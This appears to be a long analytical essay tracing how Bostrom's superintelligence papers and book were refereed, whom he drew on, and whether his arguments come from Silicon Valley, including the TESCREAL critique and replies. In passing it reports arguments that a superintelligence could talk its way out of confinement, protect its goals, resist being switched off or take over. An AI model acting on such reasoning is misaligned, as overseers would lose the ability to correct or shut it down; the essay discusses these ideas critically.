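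Bostrom's paper came out of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), not through an ordinary submission. Vincent Müller organised the conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011 and guest-edited the special issue that followed, *Theory and Philosophy of AI*. Müller (2012) explains in *Introduction* that the issue presents leading invited papers from the conference. Bostrom's paper appears directly after the introduction, followed by four others.

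Müller wrote in *Report for "The Reasoner"* (2011) that the conference had 52 speakers after a "rigorous double blind reviewing procedure", in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. The reviewers read abstracts at this stage. It is unclear whether the procedure applied to Bostrom, since Müller had invited him to speak.

A second round, for full papers, ran from 4 December 2011 to 15 January 2012. PT-AI's *Publication of Conference Papers* gives the instructions. Participants could choose papers to review, and Müller assigned others so that every author got some feedback. Each reviewer had to:

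1. give a score for accepting or rejecting the paper
2. rate their own confidence from 0 to 4
3. write a review, for which "a few lines should normally suffice"

Reviews were anonymous unless the reviewer chose to sign, and every author could read every review. Authors then had 16 days to deliver a final version.

Müller wanted this round to continue the conversations from the conference and to help him decide whether any papers were "not up to standards, after all". He warned all authors, including those he had invited, that acceptance was not guaranteed. This was real refereeing, but probably gentler than what a stranger's paper would face at a selective journal, because Müller already wanted the papers and a few lines of comment are unlikely to test every step of an argument. The three referees Bostrom thanked may have come from this round, or the journal may have consulted them separately,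 in which case the paper had more scrutiny than the conference instructions imply.

Bostrom also had several connections to the conference. PT-AI lists him on its programme committee and acknowledges sponsorship from Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, where he became director in 2011. Müller held an Oxford fellowship named after James Martin, whose gift had paid for Bostrom's institute. The published instructions had no rule against reviewing a colleague's paper.

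These connections are a reason not to treat the invitation as an outsider's verdict on Bostrom's work, but they are weaker evidence of favouritism. Four of the five papers in the issue had an author on the programme committee, so Bostrom's place on it was not unusual. By Müller's account, most of the discussion in Thessaloniki was about how minds work, and only a few speakers discussed machines surpassing humans. The reviewers therefore came from a group in which Bostrom's interests were unusual. Müller also followed Bostrom's paper with one by Hubert Dreyfus, who for decades had been the best-known philosophical critic of AI. Dreyfus warned of the "first step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that because the first step towards AI succeeded, the rest will too.

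Bostrom could get into *Minds and Machines* without Müller. The journal had published his paper on duplicated brains in 2006, and later in 2012 it published an article on controlling an Oracle that he wrote with Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Müller was not a follower of Bostrom either. He and Michael Cannon later argued that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, one of which comes from the Bostrom paper that Müller had published.

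### Oxford University Press

Oxford University Press usually starts with a proposal, because it may have to decide whether to commit money to a book before the author has finished it. An editor reads the proposal and, if it looks promising, sends it to outside experts with any finished chapters. The press says it normally gets at least two reviews for a straightforward monograph (a scholarly book on a single subject), and more if the proposal is complicated.

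Oxford University Press's current rules for authors describe the later steps. Reviewers know who the author is, because the press considers the author's background part of what they judge, but the author normally doesn't learn the reviewers' names. The press avoids reviewers from the author's own faculty and tries to avoid recent colleagues. It asks reviewers about the book's likely contribution, its quality, the author's expertise and its value to readers. The author then answers the reviews in writing and explains which changes to make. If the author rejects a criticism and gives a good explanation, the editor can still take the proposal forward.

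If the reviews are favourable enough, the editor takes the proposal to an internal meeting and then to the Delegates, senior professors from Oxford or other leading institutions who give final approval to every academic title. Louise Richardson, then Oxford's vice-chancellor, wrote in Oxford University Press's *Foreword by the Vice-Chancellor* (2022) that the Delegates meet once a fortnight in term and sometimes argue for publishing a book "with whose arguments they strongly disagree". Their approval therefore does not necessarily mean that they all agree with a book's conclusion.

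The press offers a contract after the Delegates approve, and under the present rules most of the writing may come after that, so the reviewers may never see the finished book. Other university presses sometimes sign a contract before any review. *The AE's Choices about Why, When, and How to Conduct Peer Review*, a guide for acquisitions editors from the Association of University Presses, gives competition with other publishers as one reason. A press that does this would normally need reviews of the full manuscript before its faculty board approved the book.

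Much less is known about how *Superintelligence* was reviewed. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks his editor, Keith Mansfield, for encouragement and especially detailed comments. He does not mention anonymous readers, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because authors do not have to thank them. The rules just described are also recent, and the press may have worked differently when it accepted the book, in 2013 or earlier.

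Outside experts probably refereed at least the proposal for *Superintelligence*, since it looks like the kind of book the press sends to them. It has 44 pages of endnotes and a 20-page bibliography, and a reviewer of the paperback, in *Book Reviews* (2017), wrote that Bostrom had produced nothing that could be described as "popular science". But it sold like a general-interest book, and the press could have treated it as one and reviewed it more lightly. It is unclear whether anyone refereed the final text.

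Mansfield may later have worked with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Quercus' *Keith Mansfield*, a publisher's profile of a science fiction novelist, describes a man of that name with over twenty years in computing, technology and science publishing who was then working with the institute. He is probably the same person, though the profile does not mention Oxford University Press. Editors commonly sympathise with an author's subject, and this is often useful. The outside reviewers and the Delegates are there partly so that the decision does not rest on the editor's enthusiasm.

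### Affiliation, imprint and journal

When people say that Bostrom's arguments come from Oxford, they may be referring to any of three different credentials: his job at the university, publication by its press, or publication in one of the press's journals.

Bostrom gave an Oxford address in the 2003 ethics paper, *The Superintelligent Will* and the book, but universities don't ordinarily check what their philosophers publish. His job was also unusual. In 2015 Khatchadourian described directing the Future of Humanity Institute as Bostrom's "sole responsibility" at Oxford. The affiliation is evidence that the university was willing to employ him and house his institute, but not that anyone there agreed with a particular paper.

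Only the 2014 book was published by Oxford University Press. The Oxford Martin School (2014), the part of the university where Bostrom directed his technology programme, announced the book on the day it came out. The same university thus employed Bostrom, published his book and publicised it. The press has its own editors and outside reviewers, so its decision to publish the book was separate from the decision to employ him, though less so than another university press's decision would have been.

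None of the main papers appeared in an Oxford University Press journal. Elsevier published *Futures*, and Springer published *Minds and Machines*. Bostrom had, however, published a 1999 paper in *Mind*, one of the Oxford press's journals. He was a doctoral student in London at the time and didn't work at Oxford until years later. That paper was about the doomsday argument, which uses probability to estimate how long humanity will last.

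Oxford University Press published the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* in 1999, although he worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh rather than at Oxford. Moravec's work on the retina gave Bostrom his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot*, Moravec forecast general-purpose robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He also expected intelligent machines to take over from humans eventually, and he welcomed this.

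Bostrom's book was therefore not the press's first on superhuman machines, and Moravec's was in some ways bolder. The general-purpose household robots Moravec forecast were not on sale in 2010. The press was not at fault for publishing an expert's forecast, which it did not guarantee. Its imprint likewise does not guarantee Bostrom's claims about how fast machines might improve.

### What refereeing certifies

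Referees mainly assess competence, novelty and fit. The criteria for reviewers at the Thessaloniki conference were relevance to the theme, technical soundness, theoretical substance, breadth of interest and originality, and clarity. Cambridge University Press' *How to peer review book proposals* lists the purposes of review as selecting strong projects, improving them and checking that they suit their intended readers. A philosophy paper can meet all of these criteria and still have a false conclusion, though a referee who spots a contradiction or an important paper the author has missed can make a text much better.

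A reviewer who favoured publishing *The Superintelligent Will* would most likely have thought that its two theses were clear, that its arguments deserved discussion and that Bostrom knew the relevant work. The paper may not have needed to be very novel, since stating a known idea precisely and listing its exceptions can be enough of a contribution. Bostrom told his readers that the idea behind the instrumental convergence thesis was the same as Omohundro's, and the journal still published the paper.

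Referees and editors also miss errors. In the 2014 book's example of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom miscalculated, printing 17.9 months instead of 17.97. The slip does not affect his argument, but it shows that a mistake anyone could find with a calculator can survive whatever checks a leading university press applies. Nobody could have checked the example's more important assumption, that machines become easier to improve as they grow more intelligent, because no such machine existed.

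Strong reviews are necessary but are only one of many factors in a decision to publish, according to the AUPresses handbook (2023). Oxford University Press may turn down a proposal with satisfactory reviews because it is too narrow, too broad or outside the press's current priorities. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a book is bad. Bostrom chose small journals for some of his early papers, but this doesn't prove that better ones had refused them.

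Refereeing also cannot show that an argument is independent of a movement. Editors look for referees who know the subject, and in a small field many of them will share the author's interests or know the author. In 2003 most people who had thought hard about the goals of superintelligent machines belonged to the same few online groups. A referee from those groups might have been too sympathetic, while one from outside might not have known the earlier discussions well enough to tell which ideas were new.

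## The people and sources behind the papers

Bostrom's acknowledgements and references are good evidence of whom he was talking to and reading while he wrote, but weaker evidence of who first thought of an argument. Authors thank people for small corrections as well as ideas, and they cite work they disagree with.

The reference lists also omit some sources of Bostrom's ideas. In his 2003 paper on ethics, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence may be "the last invention humans ever need to make" and gave no source. The British mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because it could design better machines and start an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom knew the passage and quoted it in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, but the 2003 paper's reference list does not show the connection to Good.

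### The five people thanked in 1998

At the end of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom thanked Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey for "very helpful suggestions" but did not say what they were. The December 1997 copy has no acknowledgements, so he probably added them in a later revision.

Finney was a programmer in Santa Barbara, California. He worked from home for the company that sold PGP, an email encryption program, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Hal Finney dies at 58* (2014). Hanson was at the University of California, Berkeley. He signed his September 1998 messages as a health policy scholar in the School of Public Health in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), a selection from the Extropians' email list.

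Feynman describes himself in an online profile as an engineer with two degrees from MIT who now lives in the Boston area, though he may have lived elsewhere in 1998. Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. McCluskey's location is the hardest to determine, because his signature from that September includes a website but no employer or town. Hanson is therefore the only one of the five with a documented address in the San Francisco Bay Area.

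All five took part in the Extropians' discussions. Feynman says he discovered the group around 1992, and he posted to the list in June 1997, in *TECHNOCRACY*. Bostrom remembered Finney, Hanson and Sandberg as among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s.

At least some of them also belonged to a smaller circle. In June 1998, McCluskey (1998) wrote in *Extropians list to become two lists* that an offshoot called the Polymath list had influenced him more in six months than the main list had in two years. It had persuaded him, for example, that AI and nanotechnology would raise interest rates only moderately and temporarily. Polymath was invitation-only. Sullivan (1998), who ran it, said that "Robin", presumably Hanson, had helped choose the first members, and that he himself still asked Robin and Feynman for advice. The public archive of the Extropians' list therefore contains only part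 of what these people said to each other. Bostrom may have heard their suggestions in private email or unrecorded conversations.

### The Extropians' list

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Most Extropians had never met another one, although the Observer called the group a "Californian cult" after its journalist visited them in Los Angeles (McClellan, *The Tomorrow People*, 1995). *The Politics of Transhumanism* describes a largely online community, with small groups that met in California, Washington and Boston. It mostly attracted young, well-educated American men with radical libertarian views.

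Bostrom did not fit this description very well. He was a Swede in London, and he argued with the others about politics. In an October 1997 exchange titled *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, he asked whether someone could be an Extropian while believing that only a worldwide dictatorship could prevent a nanotechnology disaster.

Bostrom also used the list to work out ideas about the motives of superintelligent beings. In *Superintelligences' motivation* (January 1997), he distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has both. Bostrom reasoned that once technology lets people choose their first-order desires, their second-order desires will determine what they choose. He thought that to predict the distant future, one would therefore need to know the laws of physics and the higher-order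 desires of whoever was most powerful when that technology arrived. He ended by asking for comments.

Bostrom's 1997 argument resembles his 2003 argument that a machine would protect its top goal, since in both an agent's existing desires determine what it will want next. In 1997, however, he expected agents to change many of their desires.

By the end of 1998, Bostrom was urging caution in arguments with at least one member who seemed less attached to human survival. He wrote that the universe has plenty of resources, so some humans could be allowed to stay as they were. He also wrote that allowing a selfish superintelligence to destroy humanity could be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. In another message that December, he hoped people would have time to think through what could go wrong before anyone built superintelligence.

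Other members discussed questions that Bostrom later took up in print. Finney considered the common analogy that a superhuman mind would be as far above people as people are above insects, and so completely unpredictable. He pointed out that insects can predict people in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly that avoids large animals, for example, also avoids humans with nets. He concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour.

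In 2012 Bostrom also argued that people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour, but his reason was that some means are useful for almost any goal. The resemblance makes it plausible that conversations like this one encouraged him to look for such predictions, though it is not enough to credit Finney with the instrumental convergence thesis.

Hanson doubted on the list that faster computers would bring much faster progress. He wrote that human progress had accelerated for most of the past hundred thousand years without any increase in the speed of the brain, and that in the past century computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that this could change once they greatly exceeded the total brainpower of humanity. Hanson answered that even then the doubling time might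 be about two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for the sudden change others expected.

### The definition on the list

On 4 August 1998 Bostrom sent the list an answer to the question "What is superintelligence?" (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). His definition was almost the same as the paper's, but he wrote "greatly outperforms" the best human brains instead of "is much smarter than" and listed his three example abilities in a different order. He signed the message from the philosophy department at the London School of Economics.

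Bostrom had already used the definition in the version of the paper dated 10 December 1997, almost eight months before this message. But some wording in his papers may have come from the message. The remark about consciousness is missing from the December version but appears in almost the same words in the message and the finished paper. The 2003 definition also uses "outperforms", like the message and unlike the 1998 paper. Bostrom was evidently revising the same sentences for academic and Extropian readers, so it makes little sense to classify them as one or the other.

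He wrote little about danger in the paper, but in the message he said "the big question" was how to make the arrival of superintelligence more likely to benefit humans than to harm them. He thought computer scientists could not answer this alone and wanted help from economists, philosophers, military strategists, science-fiction writers and others.

### The World Transhumanist Association

The August message was probably a draft entry for the *Transhumanist FAQ*, one of the two founding documents of the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom says he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the association in early 1998. Bostrom produced the FAQ with major contributions from Pearce, More, Sandberg and the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis. More than fifty people commented on drafts.

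By Bostrom's account, the founders wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political view, and a "more mature and academically respectable" transhumanism without the cultishness that critics saw in earlier groups. He had been working towards this for some months. In October 1997, in *Foundations of Transhumanism*, he announced a website for academic transhumanists and complained that it was hard to find transhumanist writing that academic journals might publish. When he found nothing suitable on a subject, he sometimes posted a short paper of his own until something better came along.

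Bostrom's announcement is the most direct evidence that he set out to move ideas from the movement into academic print. It concerns his motives and doesn't show whether any particular argument is sound. He was quite open about this goal, since he made the announcement on a public list and later described the association's aims in a published history.

The association also had its own online journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The journal published *Existential Risks* in 2002. Oxford's archive names the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies as the publisher, but that institute dates only from 2004, so the publisher in 2002 was most likely the association itself. The journal's editor in 2001 was Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, who met Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes that year to reorganise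 the association. Walker may therefore have handled the paper, and although he was an academic philosopher, he was also Bostrom's colleague in a small movement.

### Ten references in 2003

Bostrom listed ten works in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and none came from an academic philosophy journal. Two were his own papers and four were books about future technology. The other four were two web texts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a magazine essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and a discussion of that essay in *Extropy Online*.

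Yudkowsky had been on the Extropians' list since at least November 1996, when he mentioned his subscription in *Nanotechnology*. Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's web texts. One is about role-playing games in which a person pretends to be a confined machine, and it is the only evidence Bostrom gave that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. The other, *Creating Friendly AI*, was on the website of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Bostrom cited it when he recommended that the machine's top goal should be "friendliness". He took the word from Yudkowsky but argued for the goal in his own terms.

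Bostrom cited two references to Vinge's idea in a single sentence, where he gave the sudden arrival of superintelligence its usual name, the singularity hypothesis. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Extropy Online* published a critical discussion of the idea, and the argument continued on the Extropians' list in September 1998. In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be harder for people to understand.

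Vinge also distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff", and Bostrom later used "takeoff" for the same transition in his 2014 book. Vinge wrote that if he had to bet, his first choice would be a very hard takeoff. His second would be no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage such complicated software. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not defend them. The references therefore show where the hypothesis came from, but they are poor support for Bostrom's suggestion that the last stage might take days.

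Bostrom cited most of the books for similarly limited purposes. He cited Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, along with his own 1998 paper, for the chance of superintelligence within decades. He cited Eric Drexler on molecular manufacturing and Robert Freitas on its medical uses. He cited nobody for his most careful argument, that a machine would not choose to replace its top goal. He called this argument "elementary", so he may have thought it too simple to need a source. He gave no source for the paperclip example either, and its origin remains uncertain.

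### Twenty-two references in 2012

*The Superintelligent Will* has a much more academic bibliography. This table sorts its 22 works by origin.

| Origin | Number | Works | What Bostrom used them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic philosophy | 6 | Parfit (two), Lewis, Smith, Sinhababu, Chalmers | Hume's view of motivation, the man who ignores future Tuesdays, and further reading on instrumental goals |
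| Bay Area authors or organisations | 7 | Omohundro (three), Yudkowsky (two), Shulman, de Blanc | Instrumental convergence, the mistake of expecting human motives, the difficulty of installing goals, and reasons to change them |
| Bostrom's own work | 4 | Three papers, and a report with Sandberg | Brain emulation, harmful information, worlds with one dominant agent, and simulated worlds |
| Other | 5 | Weizenbaum, Chislenko, Dewey, Forgas and colleagues, Russell and Norvig | Chatbots, minds that can swap parts, installing goals, changing preferences, and the value of information |

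The number of Bay Area works depends on what qualifies. Including Daniel Dewey's paper would bring it to eight. The paper appeared in the same 2011 conference volume as one of Yudkowsky's, but the reference lists no affiliation for Dewey. A strictly geographical count would also include the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, who worked at Google. Alexander Chislenko's essay appeared in *Extropy Online*, so it counts as an Extropian work whether or not it came from the Bay Area.

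Oxford University Press published some of the works. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The press also published four of the six philosophical works: both of Derek Parfit's books, and the articles by David Lewis and Michael Smith in *Mind*.

The philosophers and the Bay Area authors mostly support different halves of the paper. Bostrom cited Lewis, Smith and Neil Sinhababu as defenders of the view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. These citations and Parfit's Tuesday example help him answer objections to the orthogonality thesis. He gave no source for his direct argument for the thesis, that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. In the same half, he quoted Yudkowsky at length on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where alien monsters carry off women in torn dresses. The artists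 apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive, and Bostrom's point was that people make the same mistake when they expect machines to have human desires.

In the half of the paper on instrumental convergence, David Chalmers is the only academic philosopher Bostrom cited besides himself, and only as further reading. Bostrom cited Stephen Omohundro's three works in one footnote, where he acknowledged that Omohundro had already presented the idea underlying the paper's second thesis. The paper could do without the manuscripts by Carl Shulman and Peter de Blanc. Shulman's supports a side point about agents that change their goals to make their promises believable. De Blanc's, which the Singularity Institute issued, concerns an agent that has to restate its goal because its picture of the world has changed.

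Bostrom thanked nine people by name for comments and discussion, as well as the three referees. Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache and Sandberg were colleagues at Oxford. Luke Muehlhauser was at the Singularity Institute, by then based in the Bay Area. Sandberg, who was a Swedish student in 1998, is the only person Bostrom thanked in both papers, and by 2012 his ties were as much to Oxford as to the Extropians.

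Bostrom thanked many more people in the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*, including Hanson, Pearce, Yudkowsky, Parfit, Chalmers and Russell for discussions that had helped clarify his thinking. Muehlhauser, Sandberg and Shulman were among those who had given him especially detailed comments. Bostrom added that he had tried to cite carefully, but that the book had too many influences to document in full.

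## Whether the arguments can be attributed to Silicon Valley

"Silicon Valley" can mean the region south of San Francisco, the American technology industry, or beliefs common among that industry's leaders. Someone who calls Bostrom's arguments a product of Silicon Valley could mean at least five things.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Result for the main works |
|---|---|---|---|
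| Bostrom wrote them there | A post or address in the area at the time | Posts elsewhere | False |
| They first appeared there | An earlier version from a publisher or website in the area | Earlier publication elsewhere | No sign of it |
| He derived them from ideas current there | An earlier statement by someone in the area, and signs that he knew of it | An older source elsewhere | True of some ideas, false of others |
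| They serve interests there | Money or other benefits that depended on his conclusions | Conclusions that harm the supposed beneficiaries | Unproven for Bostrom, plausible for some who use his work |
| People there adopted them | Endorsements, donations or policies that draw on his work | Leaders who ignore or reject it | True of some leaders |

Bostrom wrote the main works in London, at Yale and in Oxford, and none of the publishers that he or Oxford's archive names was in the Bay Area. His definition of superintelligence was already in the draft of December 1997, eight months before he sent it to the Extropians' email list. That list is the best case for an earlier Californian version, because an institute in California ran it. The Extropians whom the Observer visited were in Los Angeles, about 300 miles from Silicon Valley.

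### Where the ideas came from

AI companies predict that their models will write better versions of themselves. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses this as a "trope that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s". He is right about the decade, but the best-known statement of the idea from the 1960s is by I. J. Good, who was working in England when he wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965.

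Newport also complains that talk of self-improvement lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical details. This is a better objection. It applies to Bostrom's growth model wherever the idea came from, because Bostrom had no way to measure how hard a machine would be to improve.

Bostrom's other ideas have mixed origins. The instrumental convergence thesis most clearly draws on the Bay Area, because Bostrom wrote that its underlying idea was the same as Omohundro's. For the orthogonality thesis, he relied on Hume's view of motivation and Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Moravec, who supplied the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, worked in Pittsburgh. Bostrom took the word "friendliness" from Yudkowsky in 2003, but Yudkowsky's institute moved to the Bay Area only in 2005.

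The case for calling the early work Extropian is stronger. Everyone Bostrom thanked in 1998 took part in discussions on the Extropians' list. But the list's members lived in several countries, so although its influence on Bostrom is good evidence that a movement was behind his papers, it does little to tie them to Silicon Valley.

### Gebru and Torres's case

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the online journal First Monday in 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a claim about a shared ideology and community. The claim doesn't depend on where anyone lives. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist.

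Gebru and Torres write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual task. They argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays, by contrast, because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres then ask why so many researchers treat building AGI as a goal that needs no defence.

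Their answer is that the goal comes from a set of values "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Modern transhumanism descends from eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
2. The other six ideologies are close to transhumanism. They share many of its members, its hope of a technological paradise and its preoccupation with intelligence.
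3. People who hold these views are rich and powerful. According to a summary by Anuja Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres count tens of billions of dollars in contributions from a few current and former billionaires.
4. These views therefore drive the race to build AGI, even though many of the people working on it do not hold them.

They see warnings of extinction as part of the same outlook as promises of paradise, because both assume that a machine of almost unlimited power is coming. They add that a company can call itself an "AI safety" organisation and claim to be protecting humanity while it releases unsafe products and avoids responsibility for the harm those products cause.

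Bostrom's work is good evidence for this part of their case. In his 2003 paper on ethics, he expected superintelligence to end ageing, warned that it might turn the Earth into paperclip factories, and concluded that people should build it as soon as they could do so with great care.

Gebru and Torres also give Bostrom a large part in the history. A summary of their paper by the organisation Globaia lists him among the main figures in four of the seven ideologies, more than anyone else. It describes him as a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, an active Extropian in the 1990s, a co-founder of longtermism and an influence on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good.

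The same summary traces longtermism to Oxford in the late 2010s and lists Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as both a transhumanist and a longtermist organisation. Pointing out that Bostrom worked at Oxford therefore doesn't answer Gebru and Torres, because it is part of their own evidence. Their history also begins in Britain, with Huxley and the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, so it would be odd to cite it as proof that the ideas came from California.

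Some of Gebru and Torres's evidence concerns attitudes to intelligence. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than others and so lower humanity's abilities. He did not expect this to matter, because genetic change is so slow that other developments would overtake it. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologised for the message in January 2023. The message supports what Gebru and Torres say about attitudes on the list, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could have making paperclips as its only goal.

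Critics also object to how Bostrom values the future. He estimated that 10⁵⁸ digital people could one day live in the reachable universe, which makes a tiny change in humanity's chance of reaching that future seem more important than almost anything else. He once wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" if humanity recovered. This is a serious objection to his priorities, and it would apply equally if he had never written about machines.

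The weakest step is the last, which infers from shared members and money that ideology drives the race. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that profit and military advantage would keep people developing AI at every stage, and these motives might be enough to explain the race without any ideology. Comparing companies could help separate the two explanations. If companies whose leaders have no connection with these movements build the same systems just as eagerly, the ideology explains rather little.

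### Whose interests the arguments serve

Anyone who attributes the arguments to Silicon Valley's interests needs to identify who benefited and when. Bostrom's donors might have influenced what he wrote, or companies might have found his arguments useful long after he wrote them.

The best-documented donor is James Martin, whose gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. According to the Asterisk magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin was planning to support research on the future at Oxford, and then made his case to the university's development office. Bostrom had therefore chosen his subject before he had the donor, and four of his main papers were already in print.

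Martin's money could still have affected the 2012 paper and the book. Donors can shape a field by deciding who gets to work on a question full time, even if they don't ask for any particular conclusion. But Martin's career in information technology does not make him a representative of Silicon Valley. A full list of the institute's donors between 2005 and 2014, with the conditions they set, would be much better evidence about interests than his career.

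The argument that AI could become powerful enough to take over the world may help the companies impress investors. David Morris, a critic of these movements, writes in *What is TESCREALism?* that the search for AGI and the anxiety about it are together "a long bet being made with trillions of dollars of investment capital". But the argument also gives governments a reason to restrict the companies or take over their projects, as Bostrom expected them to do if they believed it.

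In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang considered whether the warnings were a deliberate distraction from what technology companies were already doing. He rejected the idea because Mark Zuckerberg would then have had good reason to issue the loudest warnings, but was rather complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine and looked for a psychological explanation.

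Chiang started from Elon Musk's example of a machine that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He thought technology companies already wanted to behave this way, growing exponentially, destroying their competitors and ignoring the damage. When people in Silicon Valley try to imagine superintelligence, he wrote, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

Chiang's account plausibly explains why the story appeals to Musk, but it works less well for Bostrom, whom Chiang does not mention. Two of Chiang's main examples, Facebook and Uber, did not exist when Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003. Chiang also suggested that a superintelligence could just as easily be a mathematician who spends all its time on abstract theorems. Bostrom had used almost the same case in 2002, when he imagined a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator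 to solve a mathematical problem. He reasoned that more computers would help the machine whatever its personality, and anyone who rejects the scenario has to find a fault in that reasoning.

Chiang's comparison even lends Bostrom some support. Chiang called corporations machines without insight, because the people who run them can ask whether a goal is sensible but the market does not reward them for asking. If he is right, a highly capable organisation can pursue a bad goal although everyone in it is able to see the problem. This is close to Bostrom's claim about machines in the orthogonality thesis.

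Technology leaders took up Bostrom's work after 2014. Musk and Bill Gates recommended his book *Superintelligence*, and in 2017 Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Musk's strawberry machine repeats Bostrom's paperclip example with a different product, fourteen years later. In 2022 he shared a link to another Bostrom paper, on how many digital people could live in space, with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", as Torres reported in *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023). Zuckerberg was unimpressed by the arguments, and the investor Marc Andreessen has argued that delaying AI will cause deaths. Some of Silicon Valley's leaders adopted the arguments, but only after Bostrom had published them, so their support cannot show where he got them.

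Adopting an argument can also serve interests that its author did not have. The science journalist Adam Becker told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology billionaires had found an ideology that convinces them of "a happy alignment between their own interests and the interests of humanity". He was mainly discussing promises, such as the claim that AGI will solve climate change. The idea that a machine might kill everyone fits this account less well, unless the people who accept it also conclude that they are the right people to build the machine.

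### Brennan's reply

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, defends the movements grouped under that label but accepts that the label can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans both believe in elections, and a medieval peasant would notice that more than their disagreements. Outsiders to Silicon Valley may need someone to point out assumptions that people there no longer notice.

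Torres sometimes describes the acronym in similarly modest terms, calling it "one solution to the problem of talking about this cluster of ideologies" in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Brennan complains that Torres often goes further and treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

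This criticism is a weaker defence of Bostrom than of an effective altruist who buys malaria nets, because Bostrom has held several of the beliefs at once. It is a better defence of his arguments, since a reader can accept that a machine would have reasons to resist being switched off without thinking that people should live for ever or colonise space. The idea of existential risk is harder to separate from the other beliefs, because its definition includes the loss of what humanity might become.

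Brennan thinks even the priority given to AI depends mostly on facts. Anyone who believed AI might kill everybody within thirty years would worry about it, whatever they thought about people in the distant future. Torres, who doubts the longtermists' forecasts, also supports a moratorium on AI research, so people with very different views can evidently support similar policies.

Brennan also suggests that what Torres dislikes is analytic ethics, the branch of academic philosophy that tests moral principles on extreme imaginary cases. Universities have taught it for decades. Brennan thinks the movements are unusual because their members sometimes act on its conclusions, while most ethics professors do not. If this is right, a habit that critics associate with Silicon Valley came from philosophy departments.

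In his 2012 paper, Bostrom drew on academic philosophers for much of his defence of the orthogonality thesis. Dung has since defended that thesis in *Analysis*, while Gallow and Sharadin have found faults in the reasoning behind the instrumental convergence thesis. Müller and Cannon have argued that the two premises of the case for catastrophe cannot be used together. These philosophers could assess the arguments without settling who belonged to the Extropians.

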